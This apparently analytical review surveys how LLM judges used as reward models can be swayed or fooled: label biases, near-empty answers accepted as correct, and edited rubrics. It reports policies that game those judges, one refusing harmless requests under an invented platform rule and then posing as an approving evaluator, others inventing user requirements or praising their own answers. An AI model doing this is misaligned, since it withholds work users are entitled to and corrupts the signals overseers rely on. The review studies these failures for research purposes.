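Armstrong and colleagues assume an agent that knows how its actions affect the learning process and uses this knowledge to choose the best policy. A policy in GRPO training does no such planning, but this difference matters less because the agents on the grid also found their manipulative routes by trial and error. Assuming that tampering affects all queries equally, *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) shows that standard reinforcement learning can reward tampering even when the agent optimises only immediate feedback.

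Whether an agent gains by influencing its reward function depends more on when the influence takes effect than on how far ahead the agent plans. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a system that can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The system loses 100 points on the first push, because Bob still judges it by his original preferences, and gains 100 on each later push. It therefore comes out ahead only over more than two steps. Response-conditioned criteria remove this delay, because the judge writes them after reading the response it will score. The system can gain from influence immediately, so training with a short horizon offers no protection. A comment under *Why we want unbiased learning processes* proposes that an agent choose each action by its current estimate of the reward function and update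 the estimate only afterwards, which is the order that prompt-only criteria follow.

The judge is a poor match for the learner in the theory. An ideal Bayesian learner updates on evidence about a fixed truth, and Everitt and Hutter point out that it can never plan to move its own beliefs in a chosen direction. If a tenant's question depends on a legal deadline and one answer mentions it, such a learner would infer that mentioning the deadline matters and apply that criterion to every answer. A language-model judge may apply it only to the answer that mentioned the deadline. The judge also discards its criteria after each evaluation, so it doesn't gradually settle on a reward function as the child does.

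Everitt and Hutter describe incentives as a guide to behaviour in the limit of increasing capability, and add that actual behaviour also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the random seed. The theory can therefore show which changes in criteria would increase reward, but whether a policy finds them depends on how much a real judge's criteria change with the response, which only experiments can establish.

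## Do judges change their standards to suit what they read?

An experimenter can look for shifting standards without training a policy. They show a judge the same material twice, with one detail changed that shouldn't matter, and record what the judge does differently. Psychologists were running experiments like this on people in the early 2000s.

### Criteria that follow the candidate

In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate male and female applicants for stereotypically male jobs such as police chief. They measured how evaluators rated each applicant on qualities such as toughness and communication skills, and separately how important evaluators thought those qualities were for the job. The applicant's gender didn't affect the ratings, but evaluators gave more importance to whichever qualities the male applicant had. In the notation of the weighted sum,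 the marks $s_k$ stayed the same and the weights $w_k$ changed, which is a selection effect in people. Evaluators who shifted their criteria also thought of themselves as more objective. The bias disappeared when evaluators had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

*Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004) describes the same behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions, some on gender and some on race. Participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to those of the competitors. This allowed them to favour a group while appearing unbiased to others and to themselves.

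The hiring result has not held up well. In *Creative destruction in science* (2020), Tierney, Hardy, Uhlmann and colleagues combined materials from the first of the 2005 experiments with some from a 2007 follow-up and tested them on a much larger sample. This time the male evaluators favoured women, by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and the female evaluators had no consistent preference. Gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria. Only evaluators who considered themselves highly objective shifted their criteria, and they did so in favour of women. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 expected male evaluators to prefer men. Tierney and colleagues think some participants had taken part in similar studies before and overcorrected because they were afraid of looking sexist.

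People can change their criteria to favour a candidate, but an old experiment is a poor guide to how much they will do this or whom they will favour. The replication also didn't rerun the commitment experiment, which matters most for prompt-only criteria.

A different experiment gives commitment better support. In 2019 Ebersole asked parents and future parents to evaluate studies that compared day care with home care. Some studies had assigned children at random and others had used statistical matching. Participants who read the results first tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted what they already believed. Others had to say which method was more valid before they saw any results. Tierney and colleagues re-analysed the data and wrote that commitment "eliminated" the pull of prior beliefs, although they used the weaker word "attenuated" in their summary table. The sample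 was large, and Ebersole had registered the prediction in advance.

Some participants in this experiment believed that home care was better but expected to use day care themselves, so they had reason to hope they were wrong. Their evaluations still followed their beliefs. Standards can therefore change without any wish for a particular outcome, and a language model would not need one either. The participants who committed in advance knew what the two methods were, but not which conclusion each would support. Commitment still worked, which suggests that an AI judge might be able to learn a good deal about a task before it settles its criteria, as long as it doesn't know which response those criteria will favour.

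The people who didn't commit can be defended. Someone with good grounds for believing that home care is better can reasonably take a surprising result as a sign that the method was faulty, and Tierney and colleagues accept that this may be compatible with rational updating. But if people change their standard to fit the conclusion they favor, that standard can't correct a mistaken belief. Likewise, a judge that changes its standard to fit a wrong first impression of a response can't use that standard to correct the impression.

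### What a false label does to a verdict

The nearest equivalent test of AI judges puts false labels on responses without changing their text. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the better response in each pair and gave a short reason. A sentence in the prompt labelled each response as the work of a human, an expert, a language model or an unknown source, or as written in 1950 or 2025. The researchers then swapped the labels and ran the judges again on the same pairs.

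GPT-4o chose the first ELI5 answer in 72 percent of pairs when that answer was dated 2025 and the second 1950, and in 42 percent when the dates were swapped. The same swap lowered Gemini's rate from 58 to 42 percent. For stories, GPT-4o's rate fell from 77 to 61 percent and Gemini's only from 77 to 73. GPT-4o's preference for the first ELI5 answer was also 18 points higher when that answer was attributed to an expert and the second to an unknown source than when those labels were reversed. Gemini's largest change, 22 points, came from labeling one story as human-written and the other as machine-written.

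These figures are net differences, although the paper defines its measure as the proportion of verdicts that flip. Verdicts that move against the favoured label cancel others that move towards it, so a difference of 30 points means that at least 30 of 100 verdicts changed. The smallest differences may be due to chance. Several are five points or fewer, and if only five verdicts changed, all five would move the same way by chance one time in sixteen.

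*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, used six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table gives its results for the stories. Each cell shows the shift towards the first-named label in percentage points, then the share of written reasons that mentioned the label.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
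|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 (0%) | 16 (0%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 (1%) | 7 (0%) | 19 (3%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 (0%) | 45 (1.5%) | 35 (6.5%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 (5%) | 25 (0%) | 74 (13%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 (0%) | 25 (0%) | 65 (1.5%) |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 (0%) | 11 (0%) | 46 (5.5%) |

Swapping the dates changed at least 71 of Claude 3 Haiku's 100 verdicts, so at most 29 can have depended on the stories alone. Labels for gender and ethnicity had little effect on any judge's verdicts. Gender labels shifted them by −6 to +4 points across both datasets, with no consistent direction, and ethnicity labels by −3 to +8. Developers have worked on those two biases for years, which might explain the difference, but the experiment didn't test that.

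The two papers should count as one body of evidence because they share a first author and both datasets, and they report identical shifts for GPT-4o's response to dates. All the judges in them date from 2024 and 2025 and are several model generations old. The hiring replication is a reason not to assume either that a newer judge has the same biases or that it has lost them.

Some shifts are defensible. An explanation of genetics from 1950 would probably be out of date, so a judge that has to consider correctness could give the date some weight. This is harder to justify for short stories, because a story's date is weak evidence of its quality. Yet the average shift, ignoring direction, was larger on the stories (about 23 points) than on the ELI5 answers (18 points). Marioriyad and colleagues suggest that judges rely more on superficial signals when the standard of quality is open-ended. Developers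 also need generative judges most for such open-ended tasks.

In these experiments the researchers controlled the labels, but a policy in training can't edit that part of the prompt and can only write its response. It could claim expertise or mention a recent date there, but the experiments don't show whether a judge would give such a claim as much weight as a statement that appears to come from whoever set the task. Tripathi and colleagues found that a more assertive tone flips preferences, which suggests that some of the effect might carry over.

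### Reasons that leave out the cause

In *The Silent Judge*, none of the judges' written reasons mentioned a label. The judges explained their choices by qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness, even on pairs where the verdict reversed when only the label changed. In the follow-up, judges mentioned the label in about 10 percent of their reasons on ELI5 and 2 percent on the stories.

The exceptions don't make the reasons much more trustworthy. On ELI5, Qwen3 mentioned the education label in 76 percent of its reasons and Gemma 3 in 58 percent, so both models could report such an influence when judging factual answers. But Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46 percent of its ELI5 reasons, although swapping that label shifted its verdicts by only 3 points. Gemma 3 mentioned ethnicity in a quarter of its reasons, and its verdicts showed no net shift. A judge's reasons can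 therefore omit a label that changed its verdicts or mention one that had little or no net effect.

How far these experiments apply to judges like DeepSeek-GRM depends on whether a judge writes its reasons before or after its verdict. The prompts in the experiments asked for the number of the better response and then the reason for choosing it. A language model writes its output in order, so if a judge kept to this format and did no reasoning beforehand, its explanation could not have influenced its verdict. DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles before its scores, so its stated criteria can influence the scores.

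But writing the reasoning first doesn't guarantee that it is complete. Marioriyad and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers planted a hint or a bias towards one answer and models reasoned step by step before answering. The models often followed the hint or bias but justified the answer on other grounds in their reasoning. Similarly, a judge that lists its principles first might list accuracy and clarity for every response, but weigh them differently depending on who seems to have written each one.

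Comparing lists of criteria therefore can't show whether a judge's standards have changed. A judge could meet the condition on IP-GRM's project page, that the response carries no information about the written principles, and still base its verdict on a label.

### Accepting an answer that isn't there

Some failures don't involve a choice of criteria. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies judges that apply a very simple standard. The judge receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and outputs yes or no depending on whether the response agrees with the reference. The researchers noticed a problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens and contained no reasoning, but the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept rewarding them.

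They then tested a range of judges on ten near-empty responses, none of which attempted an answer, across five sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions. A sound judge should reject every one. The table shows how often some of the judges accepted them, next to each judge's accuracy on VerifyBench, a benchmark of ordinary responses that people have marked right or wrong.

| Judge | Near-empty responses accepted, average | Worst case | Accuracy on VerifyBench |
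|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 94.3% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 94.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 89.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | 95.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 95.7% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 95.0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 94.5% |

The first column varies by a factor of several hundred, while the last hardly varies. Qwen2.5-72B is slightly more accurate than GPT-4o on ordinary responses but accepts near-empty ones more than four times as often. A developer who picked a judge by its benchmark accuracy would not see this problem, because benchmarks consist of responses that models wrote while trying to answer. GPT-4o is also often used as a gold judge, so an experiment that relied on it to detect reward hacking could have missed some cases of this kind.

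Average acceptance rates also hide large differences between types of question. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7 percent of the near-empty responses on questions from many subjects, but 28.2 percent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. OpenAI's o1 accepted 0.4 percent on AIME and 17.6 percent on grade-school arithmetic. Training could therefore teach a policy to use a trick only on the kinds of question where it works.

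The results give no evidence that a judge adopted a different criterion for these responses. The judge received the same instruction every time and failed to carry it out. This error in grading produced undeserved scores even though the criteria were fixed and about as concrete as criteria can be. The response alone caused the failure, with no false label from an experimenter, so a policy can cause it too, as the collapsed training run had already shown.

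When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, Qwen2.5-72B's acceptance rate fell from 87.6 percent to zero on grade-school arithmetic and from 51.4 to 4.9 percent on a broad set of questions from many subjects. Perhaps a judge that can see the question works out the answer itself, finds that it matches the reference, and accepts the response without paying it much attention. If so, the judge has replaced the task it was given with an easier one. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions, the rate fell only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues also caution that judges often need to see the question on general reasoning tasks.

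Step-by-step reasoning with a majority vote over five judgments had mixed results. It lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance rate for near-empty responses from 66.8 to 50.9 percent but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Voting, like adding up scores, removes random errors but not a mistake that the judge makes most of the time. Larger models weren't consistently better judges either. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest accepted the fewest near-empty responses, but its verdicts on ordinary responses barely agreed with GPT-4o's. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions best combined rejecting near-empty responses with agreeing with GPT-4o, and acceptance rose again in the largest versions.

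Retraining worked much better. Zhao and colleagues took an existing set of 160,000 labelled judgments and added 20,000 examples of responses cut off after their first sentence, all labelled as wrong. They excluded the ten test responses from the training data. The resulting judge, Master-RM-7B, accepted those test responses 0.1 percent of the time on average and lost no accuracy on ordinary responses. Judging by the table, though, the added examples account for only part of the improvement. Multi-sub RM, which has the same base model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on only the original judgments, and that had already cut the acceptance rate from 12.6 to 1.1 percent. The additions mainly reduced the worst case, from 11.5 to 2.9 percent. For a judge used in training, the worst case matters more than the average because a policy needs to find only one response that works.

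The retrained judge was tested on a fixed list of responses, which is easier than judging a policy that keeps searching for new ones. The judges it outperformed are also old. The newest, Claude 4 Sonnet, came out in May 2025.

### When somebody edits the rubric

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (2026) changes the rubric instead of the responses. Small edits to the wording shifted which responses a judge preferred, and the shift carried over to a policy trained on that judge's preferences. The criteria did change here, but the person editing the rubric controlled the change, not the policy.

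The result is still relevant to steering. If a small edit to the criteria can change what a policy learns, then slight differences in wording between the criteria a response-conditioned judge writes for different responses could matter too, even if the judge doesn't abandon accuracy altogether. But someone chose the edits in that experiment. A policy would have to find a way of writing that consistently leads the judge to make similar changes in the policy's favour, and the experiment provides no evidence about how hard that is.

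### Verdicts without criteria

Uhlmann and Cohen asked their evaluators about both weights and marks, so they could tell which had changed. The experiments on AI judges mostly record only a verdict. When GPT-4o switches to the other answer because the dates are swapped, it may have given more weight to up-to-date information, or it may have rated the answer labelled 2025 as clearer than before. The first would be a selection effect and the second a grading effect, but both produce the same recorded verdict, and the prompts did not include a question about weights.

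Studies that do record a judge's criteria haven't tested whether altering the responses changes those criteria. The published DeepSeek-GRM transcripts show its principles changing between runs, but those runs all used the same two programs. *JudgeProfile* estimated each judge's usual weights but didn't test whether changing a feature of a response changes them.

The label experiments may already contain some of the missing evidence. For each swapped pair, the same judge gave two written reasons about the same two texts. If a judge praises depth when it picks the first story and economy when it picks the second, its stated standards have changed to fit its choice, much as the 2005 evaluators' did. The reasons seldom mention the label, so they would not show what caused the verdict. To find the cause, an experimenter would still have to rescore the response under different criteria.

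## What have policies learned when trained against LLM judges?

Experiments with false labels and edited rubrics show how a judge reacts to changes that a researcher chose. During training, a policy could pick up a way of writing that alters the judge's standards even if nobody had thought of it beforehand. The most detailed evidence comes from Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, who trained small policies against several kinds of judge and then read what the policies wrote.

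### Training against copies of a gold judge

The gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9. The researchers instructed it to prioritize whether a response did precisely what the user asked, followed by qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy. It was also to mark down anything the user hadn't asked for, and to treat a response crafted to win a high score as very poor. The researchers added this last rule because policies in a preliminary experiment tended to write such responses.

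They then trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. The non-reasoning judges learned to output a score straight away. The reasoning judges learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning along with its scores, then went through GRPO with the reward

$$1-\frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is gpt-oss-120b's score and $\hat{s}$ is the judge's. An error of one point costs about 1 percent of the reward, and an error of nine points costs all of it.

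The policies were three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. They wrote eight responses to each prompt and trained for up to 1,200 steps. The reward for a response was the judge's expected score, $\sum_x x\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the judge assigns to score $x$. If a judge assigns a probability of 70 percent to 6 and 30 percent to 7, the reward is 6.3. Wording that makes a higher score slightly more likely raises the reward, even if 6 remains the most likely score.

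Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge ended up severely reward hacking, and most reached the judge's maximum score of 9. Larger judges delayed the fall in the gold score and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths the researchers tried.

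Both scores rose with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters. The gold score improved slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose steeply. Someone checking for reward hacking only by comparing the two scores would have judged these runs successful.

### Refusing harmless requests

The responses showed that the Llama policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had stopped doing the tasks. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits a person should change to become successful. The policy declined, citing a platform rule against writing text. It marked the end of its response, then continued as if an evaluator were now writing. This part called the refusal correct, set out a rule that forbade exactly what the user had asked for, and repeated that the request broke the rule. The policy had made the rule up. gpt-oss-120b gave the response 9 out of 9. The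 researchers inspected 100 responses by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

The judge, gpt-oss-120b, still failed to detect this pattern after its prompt was rewritten, even when the new prompt included instructions aimed at the pattern. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. GPT-4.1 is a standard judge for Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that compares each model's responses with those of a baseline model. The table gives some of the scores as win rates in percent, corrected for style. The baseline is Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts, which include software engineering and mathematics.

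| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained against a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2 | 27.4 |

GPT-4.1 gave the policy that refused requests (third row) a higher win rate in creative writing than it gave its own responses. The strategy was much less successful on the hard prompts. The policies that started from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-4B also did worse on the benchmark, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

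### Requirements the user never set

The policy in the second row came from a smaller experiment with a pairwise judge based on Qwen3-8B. Each response's reward was the share of other responses in its group that it beat. This took about six times as long as pointwise training, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. With the non-reasoning version of the judge, the gold score again fell. The reasoning version produced a policy that scored about as well as o3 on both parts of the benchmark. Without the correction for style, the policy won 99.2 percent of the creative-writing comparisons and 97.2 percent of the others.

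This policy did attempt its tasks, but it also rewrote them. In the published example, a user asked for a Python script that takes screenshots from a video at ten-second intervals. The policy wrote a script, then restated the request with demands the user had never made, including two specific headings, a fixed final word and the exact code it had just written. It then gave an answer that met all these demands. It also repeatedly declared the answer correct and added many lines suggesting that the text had ended.

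Arena-Hard's instructions for hard prompts tell the judge to write its own answer before it evaluates the two responses, which should give it an independent point of comparison. But GPT-4.1 could already see both responses, and its answer repeated the policy's script in the policy's format. It then listed seven user requirements, all taken from the policy's response, and omitted the user's request for screenshots every ten seconds. o3-mini's competing response contained a detailed script with usage instructions, but GPT-4.1 faulted it for lacking the headings and the final word, and judged the policy's response significantly better.

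The tenant example showed that when two responses are judged on the same criteria, adding a criterion helps one response only if the other does worse on it. The policy's invented requirements fit this condition almost perfectly, because o3-mini was very unlikely to meet requirements it had never seen.

### Whose criteria did the judges apply?

GPT-4.1's list is close to a direct observation of steering. The standards in it match the policy's text item by item, and GPT-4.1 wrote them before giving its verdict, which they could have influenced.

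The refusal is harder to classify. gpt-oss-120b, which also reasoned before scoring, treated the invented rule as real and concluded that the user had asked for something forbidden, so refusing was correct. It decided that a refusal satisfied the instruction to deliver neither more nor less than the user asked for, noted that it saw no adversarial content, and gave a 9. By this reasoning, an essay on good habits would have failed. The wording of the judge's criteria never changed, so this counts as a grading effect. It still looks more like steering than the near-empty responses that fooled judges of mathematics, because here the judge's reasoning describes a different standard.

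Both cases can also be described more simply as errors about who wrote what. The judges took the policy's words for a platform's rule in one case and a user's demand in the other, even though both evaluation prompts marked where each response began and ended.

The two published judgments, one for each policy, come from gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and neither model supplied the reward in training. The Qwen3 judges did, but the examples don't include their reasoning. They had learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b, so they probably accepted the refusals for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues write that GPT-4.1 tends to accept the added requirements as the user's, but they don't report how often. They also didn't rescore the same refusals under criteria written from the request alone. A judge with a rubric that called for 350 words about habits might have failed the refusal, or it might have let the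 invented rule override the rubric.

How the judges learned to reason seems to have mattered. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the imitation stage and trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. On fixed responses, the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as before, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 85.1 compared with 85.9 (100 is perfect agreement and about 0 is chance). But policies trained against such judges earned high scores only from those judges, not from gpt-oss-120b. The amount of reasoning also mattered. A judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring led to more severe reward hacking than one that wrote about 200, and policies trained against either scored lower with gpt-oss-120b, on average, than policies trained against the judges that wrote close to a thousand.

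Liu and colleagues conclude from these results that a good training judge needs access to the gold judge's reasoning and must be able to reason at sufficient length. But the results may also mean that a judge trained to reason like gpt-oss-120b picks up its tendency to accept invented rules, so a trick that works on the trained judge also works on gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4.1 shares at least part of this weakness, so it isn't limited to one model, though both judges date from 2025 and newer ones may do better.

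### Giving the judge a rubric in advance

In one experiment with prompt-only criteria, gpt-oss-120b wrote a rubric for each request from the request and the general evaluation rules, without seeing a response. The researchers gave these rubrics to a non-reasoning judge, Qwen3-14B. Before the judge was fine-tuned, the rubrics raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 41.73 to 60.90, so they clearly contained useful information. After fine-tuning, they raised it only from 87.82 to 89.72. The researchers then trained policies against the fine-tuned judge, giving it a rubric for every prompt. The policies still learned to earn high scores from this judge while doing badly with gpt-oss-120b.

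In this set-up, writing the criteria before seeing the response didn't prevent reward hacking. However, the judge gave one overall score without scoring each criterion, and the weights weren't fixed, so a policy could have influenced how the judge weighed or interpreted the criteria. Alternatively, it could have gained undeserved credit on criteria that the judge weighed correctly. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The experiment also used a non-reasoning judge, so it doesn't show whether a rubric would have stopped the refusals, which emerged under a reasoning judge.

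### Answers that praise or explain themselves

Other developers have seen milder behaviour, in which a policy adds text praising its own answer. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes creative-writing models that append long explanations of how a piece meets the user's requirements, even when it doesn't. The researchers, at Alibaba, compared Chinese-language writing models trained with a scalar reward model to ones trained with a generative judge, modelled on DeepSeek-GRM, that always compares two responses.

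This judge's weights depend on the responses by design. Its template supplies four general standards, asks for further ones specific to the request, and has the judge compare the responses before it assigns any weights. If either response does badly on harmlessness, the judge must increase the weight of that standard. Such a design might seem especially easy to exploit, but the redundant explanations grew under the scalar model instead:

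| Model | Redundant explanation, relative to response length | In-house evaluator | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples, no reinforcement learning | 10% | 3.31 | 8.56 |
| Trained from the base model with the scalar reward model | 22% | 2.83 | 8.87 |
| Trained from the base model with the generative judge | 4% | 3.84 | 8.29 |

The model trained against a scalar reward model sometimes wrote unreadable gibberish, yet it scored highest of the three on WritingBench, a public writing benchmark. The in-house evaluator, which Jia and colleagues found to agree well with people, ranked it last. A scalar reward model writes no criteria, so the policy's self-justifying explanations must have raised its scores in some other way. Self-justification in a policy's answers is therefore not enough to show that the policy has influenced a judge's criteria.

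The result is evidence against the idea that response-conditioned criteria always make reward hacking worse, but the two systems compared differed in more than the judge. The scalar run used GRPO. The other run picked one response from each group at random, compared the rest with it and gave a reward of +1 for a win and −1 otherwise. Both responses in a comparison were therefore judged on the same principles, so there was no selection effect between them. Jia and colleagues measured length and explanations, which are familiar problems in models trained with scalar rewards. A policy that had learned to influence the principles might not have shown either problem.

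Their human evaluation covered a second pair of models that started from the fine-tuned model. In 166 comparisons, people preferred the generative-judge version 28 times and the scalar version 18 times, and called the rest ties. That gap could easily be due to chance. The explanations also remained. In a published example, the model trained with the generative judge writes a farewell card for a cat and then adds five points about how the card expresses the owner's feelings.

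Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, trained a model from the Qwen3 family with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics. In early runs that focused on a few capabilities, the policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria without any real improvement. The researchers examined responses with unusually high rewards, identified recurring patterns and built a filter for two of them: praise for the user's question in the opening sentence, and praise for the response itself, such as a closing note that calls it complete and well structured. A response with either feature scores zero, whatever its other merits.

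Huang and colleagues report that the filter prevented the sudden jumps in reward that had made further training useless, which let them train for longer. Their account of the filter doesn't include rates of self-praise before and after it was added. They call the filter deterministic, but the published version is a prompt for a language model, which a policy might also learn to fool. The filter would probably catch the passages in which the Llama policy praised its own refusals, but it would be less likely to catch an invented rule or an extra requirement, because neither contains praise.

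The Chinese company Moonshot AI adopted similar rules for its Kimi K2 model. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model ranks its own responses on open-ended tasks by comparing them in pairs against several rubrics. To discourage reward hacking, two of the rules prohibit responses from opening with compliments to the user or the question, and from explaining why they are good or how they fulfilled the request. For tasks with complicated instructions, Moonshot added a separate check for responses that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

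The rules also discourage the model from saying that it might be wrong, because that is a form of self-assessment. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* warns that the model may sound more certain than it should as a result.

Kimi K2's rubrics are written before the responses, but the judge may weigh all but some mandatory items against its own "internal priors," as Moonshot's report calls them. Moonshot also keeps updating the judge during training, using the policy's responses to tasks with checkable answers, so that the judge's standards develop along with the policy. The policy therefore has some influence on how the judge will evaluate later responses, although the checkable answers limit the direction in which those standards can move. The report presents this flexibility as an advantage because the judge can adapt to a changing policy.

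Praise and claims of success can raise a score without changing any criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this verifier failure, in which the training judge gives credit on a criterion where stronger judges would not. The problem has continued since these early bans. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed to satisfy its rubric even when it had left out the derivation or explanation the user asked for. An explanation that points out an answer's strengths might also suggest criteria to a judge that hasn't settled on any, as the invented requirements did with GPT-4.1. That would be steering, but counting explanations can't establish whether they affect the judge's criteria.

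### A policy that writes its own rubric

In the limiting case, a policy has no need to influence the judge's criteria because it writes them. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, train a model to write a rubric for each request first and then an answer. They want the rubric to guide the answer, much as a person might list what a task requires before starting. A separate judge then marks the answer on two rubrics, the policy's own and a reference rubric from an existing dataset. The total reward is

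$$R = 0.3\,R_{\text{gold}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{self}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

where $R_{\text{gold}}$ is the score on the reference rubric, $R_{\text{self}}$ is the score on the policy's own rubric and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a reward for format. Half of the reward thus depends on standards that the policy sets for itself. In the theory of reward learning, this is close to an agent that writes down its own reward function.

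Yu and colleagues recognised that the policy could write a few trivial criteria and collect the points. They use the format term to discourage this. If the output has the right structure and the rubric contains $n$ criteria, the term is

$$R_{\text{fmt}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|n-10|}{5}\right)$$

It peaks at ten criteria and falls to zero at five and fifteen. Nearly all the rubrics in the dataset have between five and fifteen criteria.

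Suppose an answer meets 80 percent of the reference rubric and 80 percent of ten demanding criteria that the policy wrote. Its reward is 0.24 + 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.84. If the policy replaces its criteria with two trivial ones, the second term rises to 0.50 but the third falls to zero, which lowers the total to 0.74. With ten trivial criteria, however, the same answer earns 0.24 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.94. The policy can gain 0.10 by changing only its criteria, because the formula counts them but doesn't measure how demanding they are.

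The researchers tested the format term by training without the part that counts criteria. On EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks with expert criteria, the average rubric shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and the answers satisfied 45.6 percent of the expert criteria, down from 50.1 percent. The rubrics had begun to combine separate requirements into a few broad ones. On two benchmarks with explicit instructions, the rubrics also shrank, but performance hardly changed.

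They also trained versions of the model with only one of the two rubric rewards. The table shows how well the resulting models followed instructions, averaged over three benchmarks, and how accurately another model judged responses using their rubrics.

| Training | Following instructions | Judging with the model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.2 | 71.7 |
| Reference rubric only | 56.8 | 74.6 |
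| Own rubric only | 57.2 | 68.1 |
| Both | 57.9 | 73.6 |

The version rewarded only for meeting its own rubric improved slightly more at following instructions than the version that used reference rubrics. A policy that had only learned to write itself easy criteria would not improve on outside benchmarks. A different model from the policy judged the answers on each criterion separately, so the policy still had to satisfy the criteria it had written.

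But its rubrics became less useful to anyone else. Accuracy with them fell below its level before reinforcement learning, and even below the 71.3 achieved with the untrained base model's rubrics. Yu and colleagues interpret the rubrics as cues that help the model write consistent answers and don't need to work as general standards. The drop could also reflect a gradual shift towards criteria that the policy's answers already meet, and accuracy figures can't distinguish between these explanations. Any such shift hadn't gone far, since the self-rewarded model's rubrics covered 40.5 percent of the reference criteria on EvalAgent, compared with 44.2 percent after training on reference rubrics and 31.5 percent for the base model.

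The runs were also short. The models reached their best results after about 90 steps, whereas the Llama policy's gold score rose sharply only after 700 or more steps, with much larger batches. A policy that writes its own rubric might find a comparable shortcut if it were trained for that long.

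## Does fixing the criteria before the judge sees the response work?

The most direct way to stop a response from influencing the criteria is to have the judge write them before it sees the response. *Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, does this with its Independent Principle Generative Reward Model (IP-GRM). The paper's lay summary compares the judge to a teacher who writes the grading rubric before reading the essays.

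### Two stages and a cache

The project page, IP-GRM for Creative Writing, divides judging into two stages. With $Q$ for the question, $R$ for the response, $P$ for the principles, $J$ for the written judgment and $r$ for the score, they are:

$$P \sim p(P\mid Q)$$

$$(J,r)\sim p(J,r\mid Q,P,R)$$

In DeepSeek-GRM's equations the responses appear in both lines, but here the response appears only in the second. If the policy also answers without seeing the principles, the project page's condition $I(P;R\mid Q)=0$ holds. Here $I$ is the conditional mutual information:

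$$I(P;R\mid Q)=\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(P,R\mid Q)}{p(P\mid Q)\,p(R\mid Q)}\right]$$

The fraction compares how often certain principles and a certain response occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If the principles and the response are independent, the fraction is always 1 and its logarithm is 0. Suppose instead that a judge reads the response before listing its principles, and that half the answers to the tenant's question are evasive. If the judge lists accuracy for every honest answer and for no evasive one, the answer determines whether accuracy is on the list, and the mutual information is one bit. If it lists accuracy for 80 percent of honest answers and 20 percent of evasive ones, the mutual information is about 0.28 bits.

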